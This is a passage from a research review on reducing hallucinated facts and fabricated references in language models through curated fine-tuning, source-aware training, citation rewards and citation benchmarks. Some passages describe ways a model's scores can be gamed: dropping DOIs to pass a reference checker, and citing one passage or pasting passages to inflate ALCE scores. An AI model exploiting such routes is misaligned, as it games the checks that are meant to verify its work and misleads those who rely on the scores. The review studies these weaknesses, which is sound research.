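Training on the model's own text, filtered by the probe, gave the highest share of supported claims for every model and every kind of text, though in one case by only 0.1 points. Training on gold plot summaries made two models worse than no further training, with Llama 2 falling from 47.4% to 25.8% and Gemma, the third model, from 28.7% to 21.4%.

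Much of the improvement over the untrained models comes from making fewer claims. Before training, a Mistral biography had roughly 19 true claims and 44 false ones. After training on probe-filtered text, it had about 8 true and 2 or 3 false, and Mistral declined to write 29% of the biographies. Many users would accept that tradeoff, but the rise in factuality from 30% to 77% doesn't show it. With the random filter, training Mistral on short texts of randomly chosen claims worked about as well as training it on gold documents, which shows how much brevity alone can help.

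The team had matched the lengths, so brevity does not explain why gold did worse than the models' own text. When the outside checker filtered a model's own text, training on it beat gold by 4 to 33 points, even though Wikipedia supported the claims in both. This may be because models know more of what they write themselves, but repetition could also explain it. Each subject had ten generated documents and only one gold document, so the team trained on gold for ten times as many steps. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, repetition was what made unknown facts harmful, so gold might have done better with less of it.

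The team used the same long training for gold documents with and without the probe, so comparing the two avoids this problem. Filtering raised the share of supported claims by 6 to 30 points, so removing true claims made the models more accurate. The probe may measure more than what a model believes, because the team trained it on labels from the outside checker, using a separate set of subjects. The probe also favoured less detailed claims than the checker did, and vague claims are easier to get right.

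### Testing recall claim by claim

Becker and colleagues measured what a model knows more directly, by asking it. They took 3,468 human-written answers from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection, and prepared them for the small base model Qwen3-4B with a method they call Recall Rewrite:

1. A stronger model splits each answer into claims. It sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions, and these always stay in.
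2. For each factual claim, the stronger model writes five differently worded questions.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. The stronger model marks each of the ten answers as implying the claim, contradicting it or being unrelated to it.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions drew an answer that implies it and no more than two drew one that contradicts it.
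6. The stronger model rewrites the original answer without its unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

About 79% of the factual claims passed, and 302 answers became refusals. Some of the deleted claims were true. One answer said correctly that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The test removed that sentence because the base model said 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all matter and energy together. Another answer correctly traced a lyric to the Beatles song "Dear Prudence", but it became a refusal because the base model named a U2 song ten times. The test also makes mistakes. Of the 8,199 claims it removed, 1,575 had no contradicting answers but too few that clearly implied the claim.

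Becker and colleagues then ran the experiment most directly relevant to curation. They built three training sets from the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They rewrote the answers to keep only known factual claims in the first set, equal numbers of known and unknown claims in the second, and only unknown claims in the third. They then asked each resulting model for 500 biographies.

| Known share of factual claims in training | FActScore | Refusals | Supported share in answered prompts | Supported claims in total |
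|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.9 | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 38.4 | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The rise in FActScore from 38.7 to 69.9 is mostly due to how refusals are scored. This version of FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported, so the 214 refusals contribute about 43 of the 69.9 points. Among answered prompts, the gain is 12 points. Even that may overstate the effect of the training, because the refusals probably removed the harder prompts. Becker and colleagues found that their main Recall Rewrite model refused almost only where a conventionally trained model hallucinated.

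Training only on known claims still helps someone who mainly wants to avoid falsehoods. Based on the figures, the model trained this way made about 2,500 unsupported claims, compared with about 6,500 from the model trained on equal numbers of known and unknown claims. It also made about 1,600 fewer supported claims. On WildHalu, a broader set of 500 people and things, the supported share among answered prompts was 84.7% when all the training claims were known, 78.7% when half were and 79.0% when none were.

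The refusal counts are the best evidence here for the imitation argument. The training data for all three models included the same 302 refusals. The model learned to refuse when the other answers contained only claims the base model could recall, but it answered nearly everything when half of the factual claims were ones the base model couldn't recall. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" may therefore fail if the rest of the data teaches it to make claims it can't recall.

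50% and 0% gave almost the same result, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' straight-line relationship would predict a steady improvement. If Becker and colleagues' result holds more widely, a dataset must be nearly free of unknown claims before filtering helps. But they ran this test on one small model and could not keep the length of the training answers equal, so the shape of the curve is only weak evidence.

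A comparison of several ways to prepare the OpenAssistant answers, again using results for 500 biographies, shows that improving accuracy does not always reduce coverage.

| Training answers | Supported share | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, unchanged | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Model's own answers to factual requests (FLAME) | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
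| Human answers without low-probability claims (UNIT) | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Human answers without unrecalled claims (Recall Rewrite) | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

UNIT, an earlier method, deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. It produced almost as many supported claims as the unchanged human answers and roughly 2,900 fewer unsupported ones, with no increase in refusals. Apparently, some falsehoods can be removed with little loss of supported claims. Recall Rewrite removed many more unsupported claims but also lost half of the supported ones. Developers can choose a balance between these two results by changing the test in step 5, since looser thresholds generally kept more correct claims and more false ones.

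Becker and colleagues also asked about things that do not exist, which is closer to the problem of fabricated references. In one test, they replaced a real concept in each question with an invented one. The Recall Rewrite model refused to answer 79% of these questions, compared with 51% for the model trained on unchanged answers. However, 37% of its refusals were on questions that did have an answer, compared with 32% for the other model.

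### Damage to facts the model already had

Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, repeated the earlier experiment on newer models to find out why a model that has learned to guess would start getting old facts wrong. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested it on other HighlyKnown ones. Accuracy on these held-out questions reached 93% within two passes through the data, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. Without the Unknown questions in training, accuracy ended at 96%.

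Their explanation is interference. They treat a model's memory as a store that links a vector for each subject, called its key, to an output direction for each answer. Learning one new fact also changes the scores of possible answers for subjects already in the store, by approximately

change in score = *η* × *A* × *ρ*

Here *η* is the learning rate, *A* measures how strongly the new answer favours the answer in question, and the overlap *ρ* measures how similar the keys of the new and old subjects are. Suppose the model learns that Bergadena, an invented town, is in Greece. Its name combines Bergamo and Pasadena, so its key resembles those of real cities, and the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan. A code such as Loc_fcfb46ee has a key less like Milan's, so learning that it is in Greece changes Milan's scores less.

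The effects accumulate. If *M* new facts have a mean squared overlap *q* with an old one, then *S* = *Mq*, and the old fact becomes more likely to be lost as this ratio falls:

*m* / (*η*√(*S*/*d*))

The margin *m* is how far the correct answer's score exceeds that of the next-best answer before fine-tuning, and *d* is the length of the key vectors. The model should therefore forget more old facts when it learns many new ones about similar subjects, and it should be least likely to forget well-established facts.

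Kaplan and colleagues tested the effect of similarity using 10,000 invented places with four kinds of name, ranging from random codes to names like Bergadena. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, with larger drops when the model's internal representations of the names were closer to those of real cities before training. With a million places, accuracy fell by 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes. The theory predicts the order of these drops but not their sizes. If the theory carries over to specialist data, a dataset about a single field could be close to the worst case, because its people, compounds and paper titles resemble ones the model has already stored.

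Interference may not be the only cause. *PRISM* (2026) summarises work by Ghosal and colleagues in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts weakened a model's use of cues about the specific subject. The model then gave generic, plausible answers even when it had stored the correct answer.

The remedy depends on whether developers want the model to learn the new facts. If they only want to teach it a way of answering, they can freeze the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge, and train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. In Kaplan and colleagues' test, a model trained this way learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on held-out facts, but learned just 1% of the new ones.

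If the new facts are wanted, *self-distillation* works better. The developers first train briefly on known facts and save a copy of the model. They then continue on the full dataset and minimise

*L* = *L*(task) + *λL*(distill)

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the training answers. The second grows as the model's token probabilities move away from the saved copy's, and *λ* sets its weight. With this penalty, held-out accuracy fell by about 2 points instead of 15, while the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalising changes to the model's weights did not work nearly as well.

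Both remedies also helped on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a common instruction-tuning dataset that was not designed to teach facts. Final held-out accuracy was 7.4 points below the best in any run with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. Ordinary fine-tuning ended only 2.6 points below its starting accuracy. Interference is therefore a moderate problem on everyday instruction data.

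A model can also learn a training answer without being able to use the fact. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to their training data but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. Kaplan and colleagues tested new facts on the questions the model trained on, so self-distillation may preserve old knowledge without making the new knowledge very useful.

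### True, known to the model, or both

For fine-tuning from memory, curated facts need to be both true and familiar to the model. The gold documents supported all their claims, yet the models improved when the probe removed some of those claims. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, a model's own unchecked answers were no better as training data than human ones, but checking the model's answers against Wikipedia raised the share of supported claims from 34.0% to 42.3%. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, keeping claims from Mistral's own biographies based on checks rather than at random raised that share from 53.4% to 69.5%.

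Training on a model's own output also carries a risk at later stages. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning that rewarded six open models for correct final answers and ignored the reasoning before them. Between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in that reasoning contained a false claim. When the researchers turned such claims into multiple-choice questions, the models chose the false option 4.8 percentage points more often after training had rewarded it, compared with an increase of 0.2 points for false claims from questions outside the training set. Whether the model had retracted the claim in its reasoning made almost no difference. The results show that a correct final answer is a poor guarantee that the reasoning is true, though they don't show that a model would state the false claims unprompted.

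Measuring what a model can recall is feasible for a small dataset. Becker and colleagues spent $44 on the stronger model to process all their answers, but they doubt that the method in its present form would scale to large collections.

Developers may hire experts mainly to supply true facts that a model does not know. They can train the model to refuse questions about these facts, which makes it more cautious but teaches it nothing about the subject. They can train it on the facts with self-distillation, though it may not use them well. Or they can put the expert's source in the model's input, so that recall matters much less.

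## Controlled experiments on citing from memory

The experiments on curated facts counted claims rather than references, but a smaller group of projects has trained models to name sources from memory and then checked those sources. These projects give the most direct evidence on whether source-labelled training text reduces fabricated references, although two of the most careful ones were designed so that the model could not fabricate a reference.

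### Galactica's curated papers

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a set of models for scientific work, the largest of which has 120 billion parameters. *Galactica* (2022), the paper that describes them, examines whether a curated corpus can support a working language model. The developers trained the models from scratch on 106 billion tokens of text, 83% of it from 48 million papers.

They also rewrote the citations in the papers so that the model would learn to predict them. For example, in a sentence about recurrent neural networks, the citation became an opening marker, the title "Long Short-Term Memory", the surname Hochreiter and a closing marker. The title is a source identifier in the sense used above. The developers also tried alphanumeric codes as identifiers. Titles gave more accurate predictions, but smaller models hallucinated more with titles than with codes.

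The developers tested the models by giving them text that stopped at the opening citation marker and checking which reference they produced next. Some prompts named only a concept, such as the image-recognition network ResNet, and the correct answer was the paper that introduced it. Others were passages from papers kept out of training.

| System | Machine-learning concepts | Other scientific concepts | Passages from papers |
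|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Neural search, fine-tuned for the task | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

Even the largest model gave the wrong reference for 63% of the passages. That figure counts both invented titles and real papers that the original writer didn't cite, even suitable ones, so it isn't a fabrication rate. The experiment also doesn't show how much the citation markers helped, because it didn't include an otherwise identical model without them.

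The advantage over search may depend on the test. *Benchmark for Evaluation and Analysis of Citation Recommendation Models* (2024) tested Galactica models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on other passages. The largest of these had the correct paper among its top ten suggestions 4.1% of the time in computer science and 2.8% in medicine, compared with 19.4% and 18.7% for a standard keyword search.

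Al-Sibai reported in *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers* that Meta put a public demo of Galactica online on 15 November and withdrew it after three days of criticism. The code remained available, according to The Conversation. The Decoder's *Danger to science* reports that one critic, the computer scientist Michael Black, warned that researchers would be cited for papers they never wrote and that other papers would copy those citations.

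### Asking a model who wrote its references

If a model invents a title, it has no stored author list to go with it, so its answers about the authors should vary. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested this on six models. They asked each for five existing titles on each of 200 computer-science topics, and counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact wording found nothing. Four experts labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

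GPT-4 invented 46.8% of the titles it cited, ChatGPT 59.6%, and the three Llama 2 models between 66.2% and 76.7%. These rates cover only titles, and the models could have made further mistakes in the authors, years or DOIs.

The researchers then asked each model, in three separate sessions, who wrote each title. The same model estimated how much the lists of names overlapped. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one session produced four names and another produced three completely different ones, which suggests that the model invented the title. When a real title was paired at random with an invented one, GPT-4 estimated more overlap for the real title about 88% of the time. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether the title existed worked about equally well (89%). Neither method was reliable for the smallest Llama model.

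Some invented references pass the test because they resemble a famous work. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it in all three sessions to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the problem may lie partly in how models generate text, not only in how developers train them, because the same weights that produce an invented title can also help to expose it. This supports training a model to decline, since training can use the difference inside the model between real and invented titles. GPT-4 could have withheld most of its invented titles, but that doesn't show it had real references to offer instead.

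### Linking a fact to its document

Galactica learned citations that human authors had written. Another approach is to label every training document and teach the model to cite the document a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They used an artificial corpus so they knew exactly which document contained each fact.

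They wrote 100,000 short documents about fictitious people, with sentences such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams". Each document mixes facts about two to four people, and no fact appears in more than one document. Its identifier joins the first three letters of the people's surnames, as in bro-goo-aus-joh. Training had two stages:

1. A small model with 1.1 billion parameters continued its pretraining on all the documents, with the identifiers in the text.
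2. The researchers fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents. Each example answer ended with the identifier of the document that supported it.

The test questions covered the other half of the documents. The model had been trained on these in the first stage but never fine-tuned to cite them, so it couldn't succeed by memorising its fine-tuning answers. A developer would similarly want a modest set of expert examples to teach the model to cite everything else in its training data.

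Placing the identifier only once, at the beginning or end of the document, worked poorly. When it comes at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question supplies only a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence trained the model to predict it from a single fact, as the test required. With this arrangement, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and gave the right identifier for 47.3% of those correct answers, or about 42% of all questions.

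Repeating the identifier added about 80% more tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative was to keep only one identifier, at the end of the document, and train the model to follow its answer with the rest of the document until it reached the identifier. This also worked on documents from the unpractised half. It did less harm to the model's general language ability but made its outputs longer.

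To check whether the model was guessing identifiers from the surname in the question, Khalifa and colleagues compared questions about different people with the same surname. They found little overlap between the ten most likely identifiers for each. The surname did narrow the choice. In their printed example about two people called West, five of the six predicted identifiers contain "wes". But the model still reached 39.8% with random eight-digit codes, which give no such hint, so most of its success must have come from learned links.

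To form those links, the model also had to train on several copies of each document, with the sentences in different orders. Without these copies, it was poor at citing documents from the half it had not practised citing. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations. A curated dataset that states each fact once beside its source would therefore probably teach a model very little about citing that source, even if an expert had carefully checked each pair.

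### Practising citations on real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved from artificial biographies to about 390 million tokens of more realistic text. The text included Wikipedia articles, web pages, 22,743 scientific papers and 7,182 fictional documents that other researchers had created after the models' original training ended. Each document's identifier was its title, and a language model wrote new titles where the originals were duplicated or unusable.

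In *passive indexing*, the title follows each stretch of text, and the model has to learn the connection between them by predicting the title. In *active indexing*, which comes in two forms, language models write additional training text that uses the titles.

*Forward* text goes from source to fact. A language model picks out important people, places or ideas in a document, then writes questions that name the document's title, with answers drawn from its text. For example, one question is how the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* fits into Jack Arnold's career as described in the document "Jack Arnold (director)".

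*Backward* text goes from fact to source. A search program groups related passages from two to four documents. A language model then writes a task that requires several of these passages, and an answer with a document title after each claim. One such task is to explain how the chemical modification of polypropylene affects its use in composites, and the answer cites several papers. Writing these answers is close to what the model being trained must later do, except that it must also recall the passages.

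Every version of the model then received the same fine-tuning on cited answers. The table gives citation precision for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For Wikipedia and web pages, precision is the share of citations that an automatic judge found to support their claims. For papers and new documents, it is the share that match the one listed source.

| Training before the citation examples | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | New documents |
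|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Passive | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Passive, title after each fact | 20.5% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Active, forward only | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| Active, backward only | 31.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Active, both | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

The top row most closely matches the plan of fine-tuning an existing model on well-cited answers. This method worked to some extent for Wikipedia, whose titles the model had probably learned in pretraining and could often guess from the subject of the question, but it achieved almost nothing for scientific papers. This kind of fine-tuning seems to bring out links between facts and titles that the model already has, and to create hardly any new ones.

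Placing the title after every fact had worked on the artificial biographies, but it also did little here. Real questions tend to paraphrase a document or combine parts of it, so learning to attach a title to an exact sentence isn't enough. Huang and colleagues also mention that Gao and colleagues (2025) put short source labels at the start of pretraining documents. The labels influenced how the model wrote but did not teach it to cite. A label at the start teaches the model what kind of text a source contains, but to cite from memory it has to recall the source of a given fact.

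Better citations did not always come with more accurate answers. On the scientific papers, accuracy was 65.9% without indexing and 66.6% with both forms of active indexing, while citation precision rose by 32 points. On the new documents, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 31.9%, probably because the additional text repeated facts that the model had never seen.

Indexing a narrow collection can also damage other knowledge. A model trained only on the new documents with active indexing, then fine-tuned on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, answered 50.5% of them correctly, compared with 56.0% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. Training on the documents without titles gave a similar score of 50.8%, so the narrow subject matter probably caused the drop, rather than the identifiers.

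The additional text was seven times as long as the original documents. The longest training run took 320 hours of computing time on high-end chips, compared with 43 hours for passive indexing. In a separate experiment, precision was still rising when the additional text reached 16 times the original length. Larger models tended to cite better. Llama-3.1-8B reached 39.3% on papers and 36.2% on new documents.

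No experts checked the additional text, and some of it is wrong. An answer printed in the paper places *Alias Smith and Jones* in the 1950s and attributes this to the article on Arnold, but the series ran from 1971 to 1973. Better text improved precision, which was 30.6% when the researchers used a stronger model to write the backward examples for the new documents and 25.3% when they used a weaker model that produced more text. Expert checking might add to this gain, but the experiment compared two AI writers, so we can't use it to estimate by how much.

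### Memorising a title and using it

A model can produce the right title when given a document's text and still fail to cite that document in an answer. Using the new documents, Huang and colleagues gave the model less and less of the original text and measured how often its first choice of title was correct.

| What the model receives | Passive | Passive, more repetition | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
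| The whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and its correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

More repetition almost tripled the score on whole documents but slightly lowered it on questions. Testing the model only on documents would therefore make repetition look very effective. Adding variety by paraphrasing the documents, without practising the titles in questions and answers, also gave worse citations than active indexing.

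The researchers also tested whether the model was just picking a title that sounded right. They ranked all 6,822 titles by how close their meaning was to each question and answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average, and in more than 90% of cases at least one wrong title was closer. They then divided the questions into four groups by how well guessing from similarity would work.

| Group | Average rank of the correct title | Citation precision |
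|---|---|---|
| Easy to guess | 2 | 55.9% |
| Medium | 10 | 49.6% |
| Hard | 60 | 40.1% |
| Very hard | 761 | 40.0% |

Similarity helps the model cite correctly, but it doesn't fully explain the model's precision. If the model relied entirely on similarity, its precision in the last group should be close to zero. The model may use similarities that this ranking misses, but it's hard to see how they could account for a precision of 40%.

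### What a closed list of titles prevents

These results don't show whether the models would stop inventing titles. When a model in Huang and colleagues' experiments writes a citation, the software blocks any token that would not continue a title on a fixed list. If the only listed title beginning "Leicester Car Park" continues with "Sighting", a model that has written the first three words must write "Sighting" next. Khalifa and colleagues restricted their identifiers in the same way.

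A model with random weights would therefore also have a fabrication rate of zero. The model that scored 0.6% on scientific papers invented no titles, but nearly all the real ones it cited were wrong. Training improved the choice of source, but even with a score of 32.6%, about two citations in three did not match the listed paper. The true error rate is somewhat lower, because another document can also support an answer. A check on the new documents found this in 7% of the examples.

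Most of the remaining errors are misattributions, some of them to unrelated sources. When asked why online communities crumble as they grow, one model gave a good answer about moderation and trust, but three of its five citations pointed to an article about the far right in Canada.

A closed list could still be useful in a real product. A medical publisher could limit a model to titles in its own catalogue, which would rule out invented titles whatever data the model had trained on. The publisher would have to keep the list up to date, and the model could not cite anything outside it. The list should identify sources by descriptive titles, since codes are much harder to recall. In a preliminary test on scientific papers, a model of about 1 billion parameters correctly matched 53.3% of documents to their titles but only 2.0% to structured numbers. Sources identified only by DOI may have the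 same problem.

The list also complicates a comparison with GPT-4.1. An automatic judge gave GPT-4.1's answers to the questions about papers an average accuracy rating of 93.0%, but their citation precision was 0. GPT-4.1 received three worked examples but no list, and could write any title. It might have cited a real, relevant paper other than the listed one. It also scored 0 on the web pages, but a language model had made up many of their titles, so GPT-4.1 could not have learned those.

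### Rewards for references that exist

Testing whether training reduces fabrication requires letting the model write freely. Rushank Goyal (not the Goyal who wrote with Atmakuru) did this with reinforcement learning in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 course project at Stanford. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly indexes, and training favoured answers whose references it could find. The approach needs questions and a checker, but no example references.

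The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote four answers to each of up to 1,479 questions about COVID-19. Training made answers with an above-average reward more probable. The reward was

*R* = (*V* − 2*F*)/*N* − 0.1*k*/*S*

*N* is the number of references in the answer, *V* is the number the program finds, and *F* is the number it does not find. The answer has *S* sentences, *k* of which have no citation. An answer with no references scores −1.

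Before training, the model answered a question about the symptoms and treatment of irritable bowel syndrome with eight references, of which the program found two. After training, it gave nine, and the program found five. Assuming that every sentence had a citation, the reward rose from (2 − 12)/8 = −1.25 to (5 − 8)/9 ≈ −0.33. The model improved most on this question.

On 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each, the share of references the program could not find fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The average reward rose on 30 of the 40 questions. The number of references the program found rose from 168 to 287, while the number it could not find fell only from about 990 to 945. The model mostly added real references and still invented nearly as many as before.

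The trained model would have scored better by giving no references. If we ignore uncited sentences, the reward is 3*v* − 2, where *v* is the share of references that the program finds. This exceeds −1, the reward for giving no references, only when *v* is above one third. The trained model's share was 23%, and its average reward was −1.31, yet it gave almost eight references per answer. This is probably because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that the model never produces, which is the reason Goldberg gave for including refusals in supervised training. A few example answers saying that the model had no reliable reference might have changed the result considerably.

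Some of the improvement may also come from leaving out DOIs. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal regards this as greater care, and leaving out a false DOI does help the reader. But the program rejects a reference if its DOI leads to a different paper, so a real title that fails with an invented DOI can pass without one. Four of the six failures in the first answer about irritable bowel syndrome were DOI mismatches. Part of the fall from 85.5% to 76.7% could therefore have happened even if the model recalled no more papers. Goyal checked for several other ways of gaming the reward, such as repeating references, and found none.

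The reward also doesn't depend on whether a reference is relevant. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known papers about cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* across all answers rose from 68 to 89. Famous papers are easier to recall, so rewarding only the existence of a reference encourages the model to replace fabricated references with misattributions.

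Goyal trained each model with only one random seed, and performance levelled off or declined slightly after 750 steps. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same family, had a fabrication rate of 68.5% without this training. The method can reduce fabrication from memory, but in this experiment using a bigger model reduced it more. Both rates are far too high for medical use.

### A lower rate from a better index

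A reported fabrication rate can also fall because the database used to check the citations has become more complete. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked the statutes they cited against a database extracted from court decisions. With an early version of the database, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be invented, compared with 0.1% to 1.1% with a fuller version. Both checks used the same answers, so the drop did not come from training the models.

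The early database contained about 467,000 citation records and the later one 331 million. If one keeps a random share *p* of the records, a statute that courts cited *k* times remains in the database with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

Here *p* is about 0.0014. A statute with 3,000 citations would have a 98.5% chance of remaining, compared with 13% for one with 100 citations. The early check therefore mostly measured how often courts cite a statute. When Ovcharov removed records from the fuller database at random, the scores came within 0.018 of the originals on average.

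An independent register of legislation showed which version was right. In an earlier check on a fifth system, all 54 citations the small database had rejected were real. The large database rejected four distinct citations from the models, and two were plainly invented. One was to Article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at Article 193, and the other was to Article 1522 of the Civil Code, which ends at Article 1308. The third was to a real article missing from the database, and the fourth may have been to a repealed one.

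The low final rate does not show that these models are good at citing law, because articles in a code are numbered in sequence and even a random number below 1,308 will usually match a real article of the Civil Code. An invented title for a scientific paper is unlikely to match a real one. For statutes, it matters more whether the cited article supports the claim and was in force at the time, which Ovcharov did not measure.

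An incomplete index would do more harm in a reward like Goyal's, because it would penalise real but obscure works and push the model further towards famous ones. Goyal's program wrongly rejected about 8% of real references in a small test. It did much better than the early Ukrainian database but was still biased against works that are hard to find.

Ovcharov did train one model, in an experiment that did not contribute to the fall from 15–21%. It used preference optimisation on pairs of texts generated from 2,244 court decisions, one with a correct citation and one with an altered citation. Averaged over three training runs, the model preferred the correct version in 99.7% of held-out validation pairs. However, in about a quarter of the pairs, the altered article number was between 9000 and 9999, where no Ukrainian code has any articles, so a model could reject it by its length. Many of the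 other pairs attached an article number to an unrelated code. Ovcharov never had the trained model write its own answers, and has withdrawn an earlier claim that such a database could replace human oversight in training.

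## Controlled experiments on citing supplied documents

The closed lists of titles in the experiments above prevented the model from inventing works, whatever it had learned. Numbered passages have a similar effect, because the documents are already in the model's input and it only has to write a passage number. Training instead has to teach the model to choose a passage that supports its claim, and not to make claims that none of the passages support.

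### Scoring an answer with numbered citations

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A3*, give the example of a model asked how old the novelist Somerset Maugham was when he published *The Moon and Sixpence*. The model also receives three numbered passages. Passage 1 gives his date of birth, 25 January 1874, and passage 2 gives the novel's publication date, 15 April 1919. Passage 3 is about Syrie Maugham, an interior decorator. A good answer says he was about 45 and ends with the numbers 1 and 2 in brackets.

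Most of the experiments below use ALCE, a benchmark from 2023 with three sets of questions. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions whose answers must cover several interpretations, ELI5 contains requests from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists. The model being tested usually gets five passages of about 100 words. An *entailment model*, a classifier that predicts whether one text supports another, then checks the citations.

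For recall, the entailment model reads passages 1 and 2 together and judges whether they support the sentence about Maugham's age. They do, so recall is 100%. For precision, a citation counts as irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support it without help. Neither date is enough without the other, so both citations count as relevant. If the model had also cited passage 3, precision would fall to 2/3. Researchers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* into one figure:

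citation F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

With the extra citation, F1 would be 80%. ALCE also measures correctness, roughly the share of expected answers that the model gives.

As with the passage codes described earlier, software can turn the number into a stored reference, so a citation can't name a nonexistent work. The model might write the number 7 when there are only five passages, but a simple program can catch such errors, which Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) mention in *C2-Cite*. A passage might also mention a fabricated work, and the model could repeat it. Otherwise, the remaining faults are misattributions and searches that don't return what the model needs.

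Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024) give an example of a misattribution in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*. Asked who has scored the most goals in world football, Llama 2 70B answered that Lionel Messi had scored 1,281 and cited passage 1. The passage exists and contains that number, but it attributes the goals to Pelé.

Aly and colleagues also tested how easy the citation scores are to cheat. Their trained model had recall and precision of about 84% on ASQA. When they changed every citation to passage 1, both scores were still about 49%, so a score of 50% is weak evidence that a model cites well. Pasting whole passages in as the answer raised both to 98%, but the fluency score fell from 80 to 12. Citing all five passages after every sentence cut precision to 36% and recall to 76%. Recall fell even though each sentence had at least as much evidence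 behind it, so the entailment model must make more mistakes when it reads more text.

### Learning from cited answers

In 2023, researchers mostly got models to cite sources by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to cite. They took real Google queries, retrieved five web passages for each and had ChatGPT write answers with citations. After they removed uninformative and badly supported answers, about 8,000 examples remained.

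They then trained three versions of Llama 2 7B on these examples. The first learned to write the cited answer directly, and the second learned to copy supporting quotes from the passages before answering. The third uses their full method, FRONT, which adds preference optimisation to the quoting version. Both answers in each preference pair start from the same correct quotes. The preferred answer agrees with those quotes, and the other was written by a weaker model. The table gives citation F1.

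| Model | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, prompted | 17.6% | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, prompted | 53.7% | 17.4% | 9.6% |
| Base, trained on cited answers | 65.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% |
| Base, trained to quote first | 67.4% | 46.2% | 22.5% |
| Base, full FRONT training | 73.6% | 56.9% | 24.8% |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 71.2% | 48.2% | 20.4% |

All the Llama models cited the same kind of retrieved passages at test time, so better retrieval doesn't explain the differences between them. But citation data contributed less than the base model's jump from 17.6% to 65.6% suggests, because the chat version, with only general assistant training, reached 53.7%. Much of the base model's improvement probably came from learning to follow the instruction to cite.

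Better citations did not reliably make the answers more complete. On ELI5, FRONT's answers contained 9.2% of the expected claims, compared with 12.5% for the chat version, but on ASQA, correctness rose from 29.9% to 40.8%.

The quotes were also less reliable than the passage numbers. People checked FRONT's quotes for 50 questions from each set and found that 94% on ASQA, 92% on ELI5 and 86% on QAMPARI came from the document the model cited. A model that cannot invent a reference can therefore still invent a quotation or attribute one to the wrong document. Software can catch these errors by searching the cited document for the exact words.

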